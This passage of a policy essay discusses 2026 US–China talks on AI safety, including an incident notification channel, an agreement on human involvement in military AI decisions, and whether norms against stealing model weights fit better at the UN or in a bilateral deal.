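CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) said it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still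 did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

Bessent's aims for November were also about safety. He wanted to build the notification channel with China and compare methods of testing large models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), an article on the website of the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and disagreed about rules for AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump thought rules might hold back innovation, whereas Xi wanted people to stay in control of AI. The main result, as Bessent described it the next day, was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and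 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work.

The American press was widely reporting spying allegations involving the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Bessent mentioned espionage only to say that these allegations had not come up in the presidents' meeting.

The 2026 agreements therefore deal with accidents and the conduct of war, where each side can promise restraint without giving up intelligence collection. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses a more ambitious idea from the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks the dialogue could become a crisis mechanism in which the two governments define red lines, including one on model theft. Brookings considers this more than anyone can reasonably expect from the next phase of talks, and the published results of September and November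 support that judgement.

The incident channel could still be useful after a theft. If criminals stole a dangerous model from an American developer, the United States could warn China, and both could look for the copy. The channel would work badly if the United States suspected Chinese intelligence, because the warning would then be an accusation and might reveal how the Americans had discovered the theft.

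### The UN or a bilateral deal

The two routes suit different norms.

| | UN Global Mechanism | US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | Every member state | Two governments |
| Earliest opportunity | 2027 | The presidents' next meeting, due in mid-December 2026 |
| Record on espionage | No norm | The 2015 pledge on commercial theft |
| Whose conduct it would cover | All member states' | Only American and Chinese |
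| Norms it suits best | Sabotage, safety teams | Both kinds of theft |

At the UN, diplomats could present the sabotage norm as an extension of norm (f), and the norm on safety teams as an extension of norm (k), without discussing espionage. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, already examines what cyber norms can teach the people who write norms for military AI. But most member states have no frontier developer. They might wonder why they should give special protection to a few rich foreign companies, and could ask for access to AI or help with their own security in return.

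A theft norm has almost no chance at the UN, where any state can block it and the largest cyber powers have avoided the subject of spying for two decades. The United States and China have at least made one promise about it before, and they also have most of the developers whose models are worth stealing. They can move quickly, too. The incident channel went from the meeting in New York to a presidential agreement in less than a week, although the talks in May had prepared for it.

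A bilateral promise would be faster to reach, but it depends on the two leaders who make it, and the 2015 pledge did not last long after Obama left office. Russia and North Korea would also remain free to steal model weights, and a Chinese intelligence service that wanted to evade the promise could acquire a model from one of them.

It is also unclear who would carry out such a deal. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has a body clearly in charge of judging the risks of frontier models. An American executive order of June 2026 began to create a classified evaluation process, but participation is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it. In China, many bodies have a stake, including the Ministry of State Security. This confusion would make it hard to agree on which models are dangerous enough to deserve protection.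 A ban on copying any unpublished weights would not require that judgement, but the intelligence services would have to obey it, and Western governments blame the ministry for much of China's hacking.

The presidents' December meeting is to take place at the G20 summit in Miami. G20 leaders endorsed a promise against commercial theft in 2015, and they could confirm that it covers model weights without creating the kind of global regulation Trump rejects. That would be easy to agree on because it would change so little. Any government could still steal a model for its army. The two presidents could go a little further on their own by agreeing that the theft of a dangerous model by criminals counts as an incident for their new channel, and by promising not to target each other's safety teams. Both governments rely on those teams to notice the incidents that the channel is for.
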